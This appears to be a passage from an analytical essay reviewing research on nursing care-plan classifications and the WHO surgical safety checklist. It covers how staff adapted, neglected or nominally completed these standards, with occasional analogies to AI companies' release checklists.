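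Outright refusal was rare. The nurse in charge of one rehabilitation ward had kept the system out for more than two years. Nurses, physiotherapists and occupational therapists planned care together there, and she argued that a system built on nursing theory did not suit them. The project managers tolerated her refusal because they were getting their way nearly everywhere else. Most nurses used the system and complained about it, a combination that Timmons calls "resistive compliance". Many did only enough to satisfy the ward manager or project manager.

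Nurses usually created a plan when the patient arrived and then neglected to update it. One interviewee said that a plan might still describe a patient as sedated after three days, when the staff were trying to wake the patient up. The plan had become "a paper exercise". It had lost its substance even though nobody had changed the wording of the standard. The patient may have come to no harm because the staff ignored the plan, but a nurse new to the ward might have believed it.

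Some nurses printed the plan and updated it by hand, and one ward sister accepted this because she preferred notes on paper to no notes at all. An audit of the computer system would have counted these plans as out of date, even though the nurses were still updating them. Other practices look worse. The systems contained ready-made plans for common types of patient, such as people having a hip replacement, and one nurse said that some colleagues printed these "with no thought, or with minimal thought". Interviewees had also heard of unqualified staff completing plans, which could make a ward look good without any qualified nursing input. Nobody admitted to this on their own ward, however, so it remains hearsay.

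The nurses mostly blamed the conditions in which they had to use the systems. Most wards had only two terminals, which nurses shared with doctors looking up blood results and clerks updating admissions, and one ward might admit up to 19 patients in a day. The terminals stood at the nurses' station, away from the beds, so a nurse had to question the patient, remember or jot down the answers, and walk back to type them in. Visitors interrupted because they assumed that someone at a computer was free to talk. Nurses also complained that the systems kept breaking down. The project managers dismissed this as an excuse, and one said the faults tended to resolve themselves whenever she visited the ward. Timmons did not try to establish who was right.

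All three systems were based on the Roper, Logan and Tierney model, which organises care around 12 activities of daily living but also covers the patient's dependence and stage of life. None of the systems explicitly included the last two, so part of the standard was missing before the nurses began using them. One nurse argued that colleagues had come to treat whatever was on the screen as the whole model. An AI company could damage its own policy in the same way if the form in its release tool included only questions that were easy to program.

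Timmons argues that the systems fitted the nurses' work badly, and rejects the idea that the nurses were simply afraid of technology. Poor fit is a plausible but incomplete explanation, since earlier studies that Timmons cites found nurses neglecting the same evaluation step on paper. Evaluating a plan takes time whether it is on paper or on a computer, and the benefit goes mostly to somebody else. The English plans had fewer obvious readers than those in Tromsø, where the current plan appeared on the screen whenever a nurse wrote or read a report, and a changing staff depended on it.

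The two studies may also differ because the researchers were looking for different things. Timmons set out to study resistance and asked the project managers what they counted as resistance, while Ellingsen and colleagues set out to study how users make a standard work. If a nurse wrote her updates on a printout, her colleagues would want to know only whether they could find them, but she might have appeared as a resister in the first study and as a skilled adapter in the second.

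### Sharing plans between departments

A standard that works well on one ward may not work between wards. *Standardization in Nursing Practice* (Meum and Ellingsen, 2011) reports on another Norwegian hospital, with about 5,600 employees. Meum observed nurses for 140 hours in a surgical ward and the post-anaesthesia recovery unit, and carried out five interviews. Each department had prepared standard plans for its most common kinds of patient, with suitable NANDA and NIC terms already selected. Professional leaders had approved the plans, and nurses throughout the hospital could open about 150 of them.

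On the surgical ward, the plans saved nurses a lot of searching. One patient was about to receive a stoma, an opening in the abdomen through which waste leaves the body. The nurse opened the ward's stoma plan and selected lack of knowledge about the stoma as a diagnosis and teaching as an intervention. After the operation, she closed the entries that no longer applied and added the risk of infection from the wound. Several years after the hospital began to introduce the system, most nurses were used to the standard language and found the system useful.

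Departments used one another's plans much less. Many surgical patients also had diabetes, and the system contained a diabetes plan, but nobody had updated it for two years. Nurses preferred to start again from NANDA and NIC. One nurse thought that many plans referred too closely to their own department's procedures. This detail made the plans useful on their home ward but less useful elsewhere. Another nurse had recently borrowed some interventions from the medical department for a patient with several conditions, so sharing was possible but not yet routine.

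The recovery unit had opted out of the plans altogether. Its patients' needs changed so much after surgery that, as one nurse put it, "everything is reset". The unit used an electronic chart on the bedside monitors, which staff could read while watching the patient, but the chart did not connect with the hospital's main record. This suited the unit but created a gap between departments. A nurse there said she used to read the ward's notes more often, when they were on paper at the bedside. Now she had to go behind a desk to read them, which was difficult when she had several new arrivals to look after.

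For a release checklist, this matters most when one team relies on another's work. Suppose a company's voice team writes its own version of a test for harmful advice and the video team reuses the result. The video team may be unable to tell what the test covered, even if the wording suits the voice team's product perfectly. If nobody checks the date, an out-of-date shared test is worse than an out-of-date diabetes plan. The surgical nurses noticed the problem and went back to the original lists.

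*The Pendulum of Standardization* (Meum, Monteiro and Ellingsen, 2011) examines how adaptation develops over a longer period and compares the relation between global classifications and local practice to a pendulum. Nurses collectively rebuild the classification as they work with it, and the balance between global and local shifts over time. The paper likens the local terms to social tagging, in which users of a website label its contents in their own words, and suggests that tagging could make classifications more flexible. Practical drift, by contrast, runs in one direction. If the pendulum is the better description, a ward that has moved away from the standard may later return to it, and a single visit would give a misleading impression of the ward's direction.

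### The mechanisms and their effects

The field studies give reasons for changes, which a comparison of documents would miss. The table shows what happened to the wording and, separately, what probably happened to the plan's influence on care. The last column is partly inference because none of the researchers measured that influence.

| Mechanism | Example | Wording | Influence on care |
|---|---|---|---|
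| The official term is too broad | A note on what a violent patient does | Kept, with an addition | Probably stronger |
| The right term is hard to find | A Tromsø nurse takes the closest intervention | Official, but a poor fit | Probably weaker |
| Updating takes time and has few readers | An English plan still lists sedation | Unchanged | Lost as the patient's condition changes |
| Colleagues rely on another channel | A diet warning repeated in the report | Duplicated | Kept, through the other channel |
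| The plan acquires a second purpose | Staffing needs in Tromsø | Extra entries | Extended to new decisions |
| Nobody maintains a shared version | The old diabetes plan | Unchanged | Lost, because nurses stop using it |

Most of the visible changes did little harm or helped. The clearest losses of substance occurred where the text stayed unchanged, in outdated plans and poorly chosen official terms. On this evidence, altered wording would be a poor sign that an AI company's checklist had lost its substance. Better signs would be answers that staff never revise after the model changes, and identical answers from teams with very different products.

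Fieldwork cannot establish how common any of this was. In one plan, six of the eleven diagnoses had additions, but Ellingsen and colleagues chose that plan to illustrate the practice. Timmons reports that no hospital reached its target but does not give the percentage each achieved. A few hours in a duty room may also miss what nurses do at night or on a busy weekend. Measuring the proportions requires a count of records. *The interplay between global standards and local practice in nursing* later reported such a count from the ward and found that a surprisingly high share of diagnoses agreed with NANDA.

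The researchers' relationship with staff creates a further difficulty. The Tromsø nurses had no direct contact with the software company and hoped the researchers would pass on their complaints. The researchers did give the company design suggestions, including ways to highlight important diagnoses and reuse common entries, and later agreed to work with it more closely. This link to the company probably encouraged nurses to talk openly about their workarounds, but it also gave them a reason to dwell on faults they wanted fixed.

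These studies also do not establish whether patients fared better or worse under the nursing plans. The Tromsø physician said that patients with a history of smashing doors and walls became "meek as a lamb" after a couple of days on the ward, but credited the ward's environment, not the nursing plan. Wards that adopted the plans had different patients from wards that declined them, so a simple comparison of injuries or lengths of stay would prove little. To isolate the plans' effect, researchers would have to follow similar wards before and after some of them introduced the system.

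## Counts from care-plan records

The hospital's electronic records show how often nurses on the Tromsø ward departed from NANDA. For *The interplay between global standards and local practice in nursing*, Torbjørg Meum and four co-authors followed the ward from 2005 to 2010, well past the early months that Ellingsen and colleagues described. Two project nurses extracted anonymous reports on the diagnoses in the care plans for one year in which the ward required NANDA terms and another in which it did not. Meum's 200 hours of observation on the ward between 2008 and 2010 help to explain the numbers.

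### What happened when NANDA became optional

The ward made the classifications mandatory in 2005 because its key users thought nurses should get to know the terms before deciding whether to use them. Between April 2005 and March 2006, nurses recorded 805 diagnoses, of which 756 (93.9%) were NANDA terms. The nurses still had trouble finding terms for some problems, so after a year the managers let them write their own. In 2007, only 526 of 909 diagnoses (57.9%) were NANDA terms, and the number of local terms had risen from 49 to 383.

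The fall of 36 percentage points is weaker evidence of decay than its size suggests. Nurses were recording more diagnoses than before, so they had not abandoned the care plan, and many of the local terms resembled NANDA's. The change is also a poor example of practical drift, because managers had openly allowed it.

Two of the researchers, both nurses, separately compared each local term with NANDA. They disagreed in a few cases, mainly where one local term could match several NANDA terms, and settled nearly all of these by discussion. They judged 41 local terms to be the same as a NANDA term, 80 similar, 24 broader and 124 narrower. The other 114 had no match.

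"Wound", for instance, is narrower than NANDA's "impaired skin integrity", which covers any damage to the skin. "Self-care deficit, all function areas" is broader than NANDA's separate entries for eating and for bathing and hygiene. Of the 114 terms without a match, about 38 described problems that NANDA did not cover, such as allergies, euphoria and the side effects of medicines. The researchers classed the other 76 as errors, because nurses had entered things like procedures, observations or medical diagnoses in the field for nursing diagnoses.

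### How much the nurses agreed with NANDA

The same records give very different rates of agreement for 2007, depending on what counts as a match.

| What counts as agreement | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NANDA terms only | 526 of 909 | 57.9% |
| Also local terms judged the same | 567 of 909 | 62.4% |
| Also similar terms | 647 of 909 | 71.2% |
| Also broader and narrower terms | 795 of 909 | 87.5% |
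| As above, leaving out the 76 errors | 795 of 833 | 95.4% |

The researchers give the last figure as 95.5%, probably because they calculated it from rounded percentages, and call it "strikingly high". The figure is a fair measure of whether NANDA had the vocabulary this ward needed, since only 38 of the 833 genuine diagnoses had no counterpart.

A national statistics office would be more interested in the 57.9%, because the other entries would arrive as free text that somebody had to match by hand. A researcher willing to do that work could recover more, for example by adding wounds to the total for impaired skin integrity, but could not tell which single NANDA code a general self-care deficit belongs to. Excluding the 24 broader terms, the errors and the gaps leaves 771 of 909, or 84.8%.

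Excluding the errors is harder to justify if the question is how well nurses followed the standard, because entering a medical diagnosis in the field for nursing diagnoses is one of the clearest ways of not following it. The researchers also excluded them only for 2007. Without that exclusion, agreement by the loosest criterion fell from 98.3% to 87.5% between the two periods, and unmatched entries rose from 14 to 114. The published 2013 abstract of *The interplay between global standards and local practice in nursing* still calls the proportion surprisingly high, without giving a percentage, and mentions a gradual increase in the nurses' own concepts.

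The "similar" category is debatable too. Nurses avoided NANDA's "risk for violence" for agitated patients because they felt the term implied intent, and wrote "risk for aggressive behaviour" instead. Counting the two as equivalent discards the distinction the nurses wanted to make.

The same term can also mean different things on different wards. On this ward "anxiety" usually accompanied depression or dementia, but on a surgical ward it might mean fear of an operation. Nurses may also choose different terms for the same patient. *Standardized Nursing Terminologies and Electronic Health Records* (Bertocchi, Petrucci and colleagues, 2025) found that agreement between nurses on diagnoses ranged from 47% to nearly 98% in the studies that measured it.

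Narrower items would be the main problem for an AI company that compared its teams' checklists this way. A narrower nursing term gives colleagues more detail about the patient, but a narrower safety test usually checks less. If the checklist required a test of whether a model helps with weapons, and one team asked only about firearms, this method would class the team's test as "narrower" and count it as agreement. In Tromsø, the narrower terms alone added nearly 14 percentage points to agreement. The company should count such tests as departures until someone shows that the missing part doesn't matter for the product.

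The researchers interpret the high agreement as evidence of co-construction, since nurses who were free to write anything still relied on NANDA. The count alone cannot establish this, because "wound" had been part of the ward's language for many years and nurses may not have taken it from NANDA. A comparison with the ward's paper records from before 2005 would have helped to distinguish terms borrowed from NANDA from those the ward already used.

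The observations and interviews are better evidence of influence. Some nurses wrote "impaired physical mobility with risk for fall", which combines two NANDA diagnoses, so they probably knew the list. One nurse said it was easier to change an existing classification than to "reinvent the wheel".

These findings come from one ward, and the researchers do not claim that the 95.5% would hold elsewhere. Two of them had taken part in the local project, and the count began as part of an internal evaluation. They knew the ward well, but they also had some stake in the result, which depended on their own judgement of what counted as a match. The result would be more convincing if outsiders repeated the matching. The count measures fidelity but includes no patient outcomes, so it does not show whether the change in terms affected care.

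### Ten clicks or five

Convenience may explain part of the shift. Adding a NANDA diagnosis took ten mouse clicks, compared with five for a local one. To record "anxiety related to depression" in the approved way, a nurse had to search for "anxiety", select it and put the rest in a comment field. Once they knew NANDA's vocabulary, some nurses found it easier to type the whole phrase as a local diagnosis.

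The 41 local terms judged the same as NANDA's are the best evidence for this explanation. Nurses who typed these terms gained no precision over the official entry, so they were probably saving time or had not found it. The extra clicks may also explain many of the 124 narrower terms, because nurses could have recorded the same detail by adding a comment to a NANDA term. These two groups make up 43% of the local terms. The extra clicks cannot explain the 38 diagnoses that NANDA lacked.

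The extra clicks presumably existed in the first year too, when nurses used NANDA for nearly every diagnosis, so the rule was apparently enough to make them accept the inconvenience. The hospital could have separated the effect of the software from that of the rule by making both kinds of entry equally quick and counting again.

The nurses later made their own terms even easier to use. One suggested to a colleague that they "write down all these local terms that are buzzing around", and they made a list on paper. Others then used a function meant for standard care plans to load the list into the record system, where anyone could choose from it, so the local terms became a small standard of their own.

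The nurses discussed terms in the office, read one another's plans for ideas, and projected the plans on the wall at handover meetings. The nurse in charge of professional development also regularly helped colleagues with their plans. This continuing attention may be one reason the local terms stayed so close to NANDA.

### Standard plans at Akershus University Hospital

*The Standardized Nurse*, by Pedersen and colleagues, describes Akershus University Hospital, a much larger Norwegian hospital that did less to keep up its training. It had 820 beds and had used an electronic nursing module since 2005. Its staff had prepared 406 standardised plans with NANDA and NIC terms already selected, 17 of them for cardiology. The researchers observed the 28-bed cardiology department for 170 hours in 2009 and 2010.

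Over four consecutive weeks, 40% of the department's patients had a care plan, and 42% of those patients had a standardised one, which is about 17% of all patients in the department. The share for the whole hospital was close to 20%. These percentages are not comparable with those from Tromsø, where the researchers counted diagnoses within care plans rather than patients with care plans.

Cardiology staff said they had used the plans more before 2008, when the hospital moved to new premises and reorganised its wards. Pedersen and colleagues attribute the fall to the move, changes in personnel and the arrival of several other new standards. Their observations support the explanation that personnel changes contributed. When the department introduced the plans, managers set aside time each morning to discuss progress and later went through the plans' content with each nurse, but nobody repeated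 this for newcomers. Nurses with less than two years in the department had received no training in how or why to use the plans, and they mostly wrote free text or updated plans that experienced colleagues had started.

The size of the fall is unknown because the study gives no figure from before the move. Use was fairly stable in the hospital's logs, but they covered only six months, so they cannot confirm or rule out an earlier decline.

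Even experienced nurses had trouble finding plans written for other specialties. One searched for a plan for nausea under several terms, gave up and recorded the nausea as free text. The hospital had a general plan for nausea, but its search engine required the right words in the right order. Nurses could always use free text instead of a plan. *Introducing standardised care plans as a new recording tool*, a study of three Norwegian municipalities, likewise found that partial implementation allowed nurses not to use the plans.

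Akershus also adopted a national set of 267 nursing procedures. The hospital replaced its own procedures with 191 of these (72%), adjusted 47 to local practice and advised against using 26. The documents suggest much greater success here, but more than three years later nurses still made limited use of the procedures. Experienced nurses found the database slow to search and preferred to ask a colleague or look in a small handwritten manual. Newly qualified nurses had learned to use the database during their training, but few could create the standardised plans that linked to it.

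A nurse who never opened the database may still have followed the procedures, since the handwritten manuals summarised them and experienced nurses knew the common ones by heart. Counting visits to the database would therefore overstate the loss. The greater danger was that a nurse would miss an update, because the hospital revised the procedures every year but the manuals changed only when someone rewrote them.

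Pedersen and colleagues call this a partial success because they compare it with the claim that standardising hospital work is futile. If that claim were true, hardly anyone would have used the plans. They also count other changes at the hospital towards this success, including a "silent handover", in which nurses start a shift by reading the written record instead of listening to an oral report. The cardiology nurses unanimously supported it because it saved time.

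This is a low bar, because a single working example is enough to refute the claim that standardisation is impossible. A manager who wanted a plan for every patient would see mostly failure. A release checklist used only 17% of the time would also be an obvious failure, since about five releases in six would go out without the check.

The quality of the existing plans is more informative than their number. Experienced nurses usually wrote thorough plans on a patient's first day but did not update them well enough afterwards. Pedersen and colleagues found the same weakness as Timmons in England. This weakness matters more where the handover is silent, because nobody mentions that the plan is out of date.

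### Use of the classifications since 2023

Recent surveys suggest that many nurses hardly use standard terms, so they often have little to adapt. In *Exploring the Knowledge and Use of Standardised Nursing Terminology Across Australia*, Jedwab, Holzhauser and colleagues (2024) found that just over half of responding nurses had known about such terminologies before the survey, and just under half had ever used one.

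Dos Santos, D'Agostino and colleagues (2024) report a similar picture in Europe in *Improving the quality of nursing care through standardized nursing languages*. They surveyed 17 experts in 14 countries, most of them European, and held discussions with 147 people at two conferences. Participants described low uptake, high costs and unclear benefits. Students learned the standard terms at nursing school but went back to narrative notes when they started work. Most participants belonged to an organisation that promotes these terminologies or attended its conferences, so they had little reason to belittle the terminologies, but they had reason to stress the need for more training and research money.

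Even where NANDA is well established, nurses value it more than they use it. In *An Evaluation of the NANDA International, Inc., Diagnostic Classification Among Spanish Nurses*, Rodríguez-Suárez, Mariscal-Crespo and colleagues (2025) asked 483 nurses to rate statements from 1 to 6. On average, the nurses gave 4.12 to "NANDA-I is useful", 3.53 to the statement that it is applied in clinical practice, and 3.06 to the statement that nurses accept it as part of that practice. Academics and researchers rated its usefulness at 5.07, and hospital nurses rated it at 3.99. The survey probably overstates enthusiasm, because the researchers recruited partly through the Spanish association for nursing diagnoses. In a study of 54 nurses, *The Integration of AI into the Nursing Process* (2025), just over half thought the classifications took too much time, and only 16.7% used them at handovers or in daily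 care.

Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge–Attitude–Practice Toward Standardized Nursing Terminology Among Nurses in a Tertiary Hospital*, found a similar gap among 515 nurses at one Chinese hospital. On a five-point scale, the nurses averaged about 3.9 for attitudes, 2.9 for practice and 2.5 for knowledge. They named extra workload as the main barrier. The hospital had so far trained only its head nurses, so the low practice score reflects how recently the standard was introduced rather than a loss of substance over time.

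Widespread use does not guarantee useful data either. *Standardized language systems used by nurses in palliative care in Portugal* (Bragança, Tavares and colleagues, 2023) reports replies from 56 of the 108 nursing teams contacted. Of these, 94.6% used the International Classification for Nursing Practice, a different standard list, but 39.3% had record systems that did not allow nursing data to be measured or retrieved. Their records might still help colleagues at the bedside, but they could not supply comparable statistics. The nurses could not have solved this by following the classification more closely, because the problem was in the record systems.

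### Effects on patients

The evidence on whether the classifications improve care is weak. Bertocchi, Dante and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of standardized nursing terminologies on patient and organizational outcomes*, reviewed 53 studies but could combine the results of only seven. They concluded that studies using standard terminologies showed significant improvements, but rated the certainty of the combined evidence as low or very low. The NANDA Foundation funded the review.

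Some of the results do not test the terminology itself. Intensive care patients with more NANDA diagnoses tended to stay longer, with a correlation of 0.38. This suggests that the diagnoses help identify patients who need more care, not that recording them benefits those patients. The largest improvements came from nurse-led programmes for patients leaving hospital, which used another classification, the Omaha System. These patients gained knowledge and confidence, and their odds of readmission were less than half those of patients who received routine care. But they also received extra support, which might have worked just as well with notes in ordinary language.

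A Turkish trial in the review, of 62 elderly women with incontinence in nursing homes, shows why a comparison group matters. The women whose nurses used care plans based on NANDA, NIC and a companion list of outcomes improved significantly over 12 weeks. But the severity of their incontinence, their symptoms and their quality of life did not differ significantly from those of the women who received usual care.

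The largest study in another review, *Effectiveness of a Standardized Nursing Process Using NANDA International, Nursing Interventions Classification* (Rodríguez-Suárez, González-de la Torre and colleagues, 2023), followed 23,488 primary-care patients in Spain for two years. Some health centres planned care with the standard terms and others kept their usual records. Patients in both groups improved moderately. Long-term blood sugar improved significantly more with the standard terms, but systolic blood pressure improved significantly more without them. After the researchers adjusted for age, sex, treatment and exercise, the only significant advantage of the standard terms was a 0.33 mmHg difference in diastolic blood pressure, too small to matter to a patient.

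Supporters of the classifications are more confident. In *Future advancement of health care through standardized nursing terminologies*, Dunn Lopez, Heermann Langford and colleagues argue that analyses of existing records have repeatedly shown that nursing data are valuable. Such analyses can show that the data are useful to researchers and managers, but patients benefit only if someone then changes their care.

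A more direct test would be whether nurses who use standard terms leave less necessary care undone. *Exploring the nexus between the standardized nursing terminologies and the unfinished nursing care phenomenon* searched for studies of this question but found none that met its criteria. The reviewers read one paper in full and excluded it.

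## Trials and before-and-after studies of the surgical safety checklist

Nursing classifications name care but don't check it, so they are a poor guide to whether a checklist that has lost its substance would hurt anyone. The World Health Organization (WHO)'s Surgical Safety Checklist, published in 2008, is much closer to a release checklist. Staff go through a list of questions before they proceed, someone usually records that they did, and researchers have compared deaths and complications with and without the checklist.

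### Three pauses in an operation

Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested a 19-item version, which the surgical team confirms aloud at three points. At "sign in", before the anaesthetic, at least a nurse and an anaesthetist confirm the patient's identity, the operation and where on the body it will take place. They ask about allergies, check the patient's oxygen monitor, and prepare for a difficult airway or heavy bleeding. The patient is normally still awake and can correct a mistake.

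"Time out" comes just before the first cut. Everyone gives their name and role and confirms the patient and site again. The surgeon, the anaesthetist and the nurses each say what might go wrong. They also confirm that any antibiotics needed to prevent infection were given within the past hour and that the right scans are on display.

"Sign out" comes before the patient leaves the operating room. The team checks the count of needles, sponges and instruments, in case one was left inside the patient. It also checks the labels on any specimens, reports faulty equipment and discusses the patient's recovery.

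One person could count the sponges, but introductions and the discussion of likely problems only work if people talk and listen, and a ticked box is poor evidence that they did.

### The eight-hospital study

Haynes and colleagues introduced the checklist in eight hospitals, in settings as different as Seattle and Ifakara, Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients beforehand and 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with a major complication fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. The paper reports no confidence intervals, but a rough calculation from the published rates gives 95% intervals of 0.2 to 1.2 percentage points for the fall in deaths and 2.7 to 5.3 percentage points for the fall in complications.

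The Harvard Gazette's *Surgical safety checklist drops deaths and complications by more than one third* (2009) quoted the senior author, Atul Gawande, calling the results "startling". Four countries had already set up national programmes to introduce the checklist.

The study had no comparison hospitals, so any other improvement during those months would have made the checklist look more effective. Besides the checklist, each hospital had a local leader, support from management, training, a visit from the researchers and information about its own weaknesses.

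The researchers also recorded whether each patient received six safety steps. The share who received all six rose from 34.2% to 56.7%, but this measure was a poor guide to which hospitals improved. The hospital with the largest fall in complications, from 21.4% to 5.5%, did not complete all six steps for any patient in either period. However, the share of its patients who received antibiotics on time when they needed them rose from 29.8% to 96.2%, and wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. Giving antibiotics on time seems to have mattered more there than completing all six steps.

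Another hospital completed all six steps for 94% of its patients before the checklist was introduced, and this share hardly changed afterwards. Its complication rate still fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Better conversation within the team might explain the fall, but so might chance or staff knowing that researchers were watching.

### Ontario's 101 hospitals

From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to publish how often they used a surgical checklist. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) studied nearly every hospital in the province that performed surgery. For each one, they compared a three-month period before it adopted a checklist with a three-month period afterwards. The study included 109,341 procedures from before adoption and 106,370 from after.

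After adjustment for differences between patients, the death rate was 0.71% before adoption (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.76) and 0.65% afterwards (0.60 to 0.70). The odds of dying were 9% lower, but the confidence interval extended from 20% lower to 3% higher. Complications barely changed, from 3.86% to 3.82%, with an odds ratio of 0.97 (0.90 to 1.03). These results are compatible with a modest benefit, but not with one close to the near-halving of deaths in the eight hospitals. Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations in every period after June 2010.

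### A stepped-wedge trial in Norway

Neither of these studies could fully separate the checklist's effect from other changes over time. Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, tried to do this with a stepped-wedge trial, in which every group eventually receives the treatment and only the order is random. Five surgical specialties in two Norwegian hospitals began without the checklist. After three months, they started using it one after another, three to four weeks apart, and each specialty kept using it once it had started.

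For part of the trial, some specialties were therefore using the checklist while others were still waiting for it. If care was improving throughout the hospitals for some unrelated reason, patients in the waiting specialties should also have done better. The design is useful when managers want everyone to have the treatment eventually, or cannot train everyone at once.

Complications fell from 19.9% of 2,212 operations without the checklist to 12.4% of 3,083 operations with it, a drop of 7.5 percentage points (confidence interval 5.5 to 9.5). Where teams completed all three parts, the complication rate was 11.5%. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, but the confidence interval ranged from a fall of 1.3 points to a rise of 0.2, so the trial did not establish that the checklist reduced deaths.

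The reduction in complications remained after adjustment for age, illness, type of surgery and time. However, it is based on only five groups, and the mix of patients changed considerably. Orthopaedic operations made up 33% of the total before the checklist and 55% of the fully compliant cases afterwards. Where teams used the checklist only partly or not at all, the complication rate calculated from the published figures is about 15%. This is well below the original 19.9%, so either good habits spread to those operations or part of the improvement had another cause.

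### Why the results differ

Many defenders of the checklist blamed Ontario's result on poor execution. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* reports that the patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape doubted hospitals were using the checklist as often as they claimed. Urbach and colleagues also considered this possible, since Ontario had not required formal team training. They cite a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed the checklist in only 39% of operations after it became compulsory. Deaths fell only among patients whose checklists were fully completed, though they thought selection probably explained much of the difference. Teams may skip questions in the emergencies that patients are least likely to survive.

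Poor execution is a plausible explanation, but it is too easy to invoke for any disappointing result. Nobody watched a representative sample of Ontario's operations, so the true rate of checklist use is unknown. Over a third of the hospitals adopted their checklist in April 2010, shortly before public reporting began, as one would expect from decoupling. If these late adopters were mainly keeping up appearances, earlier and presumably keener hospitals should have gained more, but Urbach and colleagues found no substantial difference between the two groups, which fits badly with poor execution as the explanation.

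Critics disagreed about how adaptation had affected the result. *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (Møller, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) summarises objections that most Ontario hospitals had used an unmodified WHO checklist and had not involved the staff. However, of the 92 hospitals that supplied a copy of their checklist, only four used the WHO's, while 79 used a Canadian version and nine had written their own. The effect did not vary substantially with the type of checklist. Wards may have made further changes that these categories don't capture, but the comparison does not support the idea that too little or too much adaptation caused the disappointing result.

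Short follow-up is a weaker explanation. Ontario's second measurement period began three months after adoption, whereas Haynes and colleagues started counting in the first week and still found a large improvement. Urbach and colleagues also tried longer and shorter periods and got similar results.

The first estimate of lives saved was probably too high, at least for rich countries. Staff often work more carefully when they know researchers are studying them, and journals are more likely to publish successes. Even in the eight-hospital study, the fall in deaths at the four hospitals in richer countries, from 0.9% to 0.6%, was not statistically significant. The Norwegian trial did not find a significant overall fall in deaths either. The reduction in complications is harder to dismiss because it also appeared in the trial with the best design, but it came from checklists combined with training.

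### Recorded and observed completion

Hospitals often know only that someone ticked the boxes on the checklist. A systematic review, *Effect of the surgical safety checklist on provider and patient outcomes* (2022), found little literature on how teams actually complete it. The study by Møller and colleagues offers unusually direct evidence by comparing the electronic record with video and audio recordings of the same operations.

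The researchers assessed recordings of 45 gynaecological operations in one Copenhagen operating room in 2021. The hospital's own version of the checklist had 28 items, which a nurse ticked off on a computer. Staff completed an average of 89% of the items (84 to 94) according to the computer records, but 47% (43 to 50) according to the recordings.

| Item | Ticked in the record | Said aloud at the right time |
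|---|---|---|
| Patient's identity, at time out | 100% | 100% |
| Surgeon's review of likely problems | 91% | 69% |
| Anaesthetic staff's review of likely problems | 89% | 22% |
| Team introductions | 96% | 7% |
| Risk of heavy blood loss | 69% | 4% |
| Count of needles, sponges and instruments, where a sign out took place | 100% | 42% |

The researchers counted an item as done only if someone said it aloud at the right stage, so the gap does not mean that staff invented half their answers. For instance, staff counted the sponges and instruments in every operation, but often too early to reflect what was in use when the surgeon closed the wound. They also checked the oxygen monitor without mentioning it. The figure for introductions is stronger evidence of invented answers, because introductions have to be spoken.

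Both sources showed a sign in and a time out in every operation, so a hospital that checked only whether those pauses had taken place would have found nothing wrong. The typical time out lasted about 40 seconds. One operating room cannot represent all hospitals, but staff had agreed to the recording, so the gap between the sources on finer details is unlikely to come from people who thought nobody would find out.

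Observers found similar problems elsewhere. Colorado hospitals had described the checklist as standard practice, but *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* (Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues, 2015) found shortcomings across 854 direct observations at ten of them. *A qualitative study comparing experiences of the surgical safety checklist in hospitals* (Aveling, McCulloch and Dixon-Woods, 2013) found fully completed forms in British operating rooms where some staff were distracted, dismissive or absent during the checks. At a hospital in a low-income country, the researchers watched a nurse fill in the form almost without speaking to anyone and put it on top of a cupboard.

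Gagliardi, Straus and colleagues (2014), in *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists*, interviewed 51 Canadian nurses, surgeons and anaesthetists, 17 of them in Ontario. Several said colleagues marked the checklist as complete when it was not. An Ontario surgeon said nurses had reason to do this, because a manager would otherwise ask why the operation had gone ahead. Staff also complained of extra paperwork, little training and surgeons who refused to take part.

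Most of the people invited to the study did not take part, so these accounts cannot show how common the practice was. Many interviewees also said that the checklist had improved communication or the supply of equipment and antibiotics, and a few said that it had prevented incidents.

The gaps may be easier to see where there is less pressure to show a perfect record. *Compliance and completeness of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist* (2026), an audit of a neurosurgical centre in Nepal, found that staff had not filled in the form for 38% of emergency operations.

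### Hospitals' changes to the checklist

The WHO checklist form, as reproduced in ACHC's *Surgical Safety Checklist* (2024), includes the sentence "Additions and modifications to fit local practice are encouraged." Both the eight-hospital study and the Norwegian trial adjusted the checklist to local routines before using it, so their favourable results came from adapted versions and offer no evidence that the original wording would have worked better.

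*World Health Organization Surgical Safety Checklist Modification* (Solsky et al., 2020) compared 155 hospital checklists with the original and found that all of them had been changed. The median checklist had 36 items, compared with 28 in the original by the paper's count, and hospitals had added a median of 13 new items. Since the lists grew by only about eight items, many hospitals must also have removed or merged some. The most common addition, on 84% of the lists, concerned implants or special equipment, and another frequent one concerned preventing blood clots. Both are useful, but one person can answer them from the notes, so a longer list does not necessarily give the team more to discuss.

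Gagliardi and colleagues found that some changes removed the teamwork. Hospitals altered who had to be present and where staff completed each part to suit existing habits, so the whole team might never meet at the intended moment. Small hospitals were more likely to drop the introductions. Most interviewees saw modification as necessary and did not worry that it might weaken the checklist. Omitting introductions may be harmless in a hospital where the same few people work together every day, but nobody appears to have tested this.

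Other changes made the checklist more usable. At a hospital in Ethiopia, sign in took place in a small side room before staff had connected the patient to any monitors. *Implementation of the WHO Surgical Safety Checklist in an Ethiopian Referral Hospital* reports that staff moved the equipment questions to the time out, when they could answer them. They also named a leader for each part. More debatably, they left out the signature because people feared blame if something went wrong. This probably encouraged use, but it made it harder to establish who had confirmed what.

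Leaving a checklist unchanged also has risks. Turley, Elam and Brindle (2023), in *International Perspectives on Modifications to the Surgical Safety Checklist*, interviewed 51 people in high-income hospitals and found that a checklist might go unrevised for many years. Interviewees valued changes that dealt with local problems and gave staff a sense of ownership. *Transforming team performance through reimplementation of the surgical safety checklist* reports that two academic hospitals redesigned and relaunched a poorly used checklist, after which staff completed more items and followed them more faithfully. An exploratory analysis suggested that patients did better too.

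### Completion rates and AI releases

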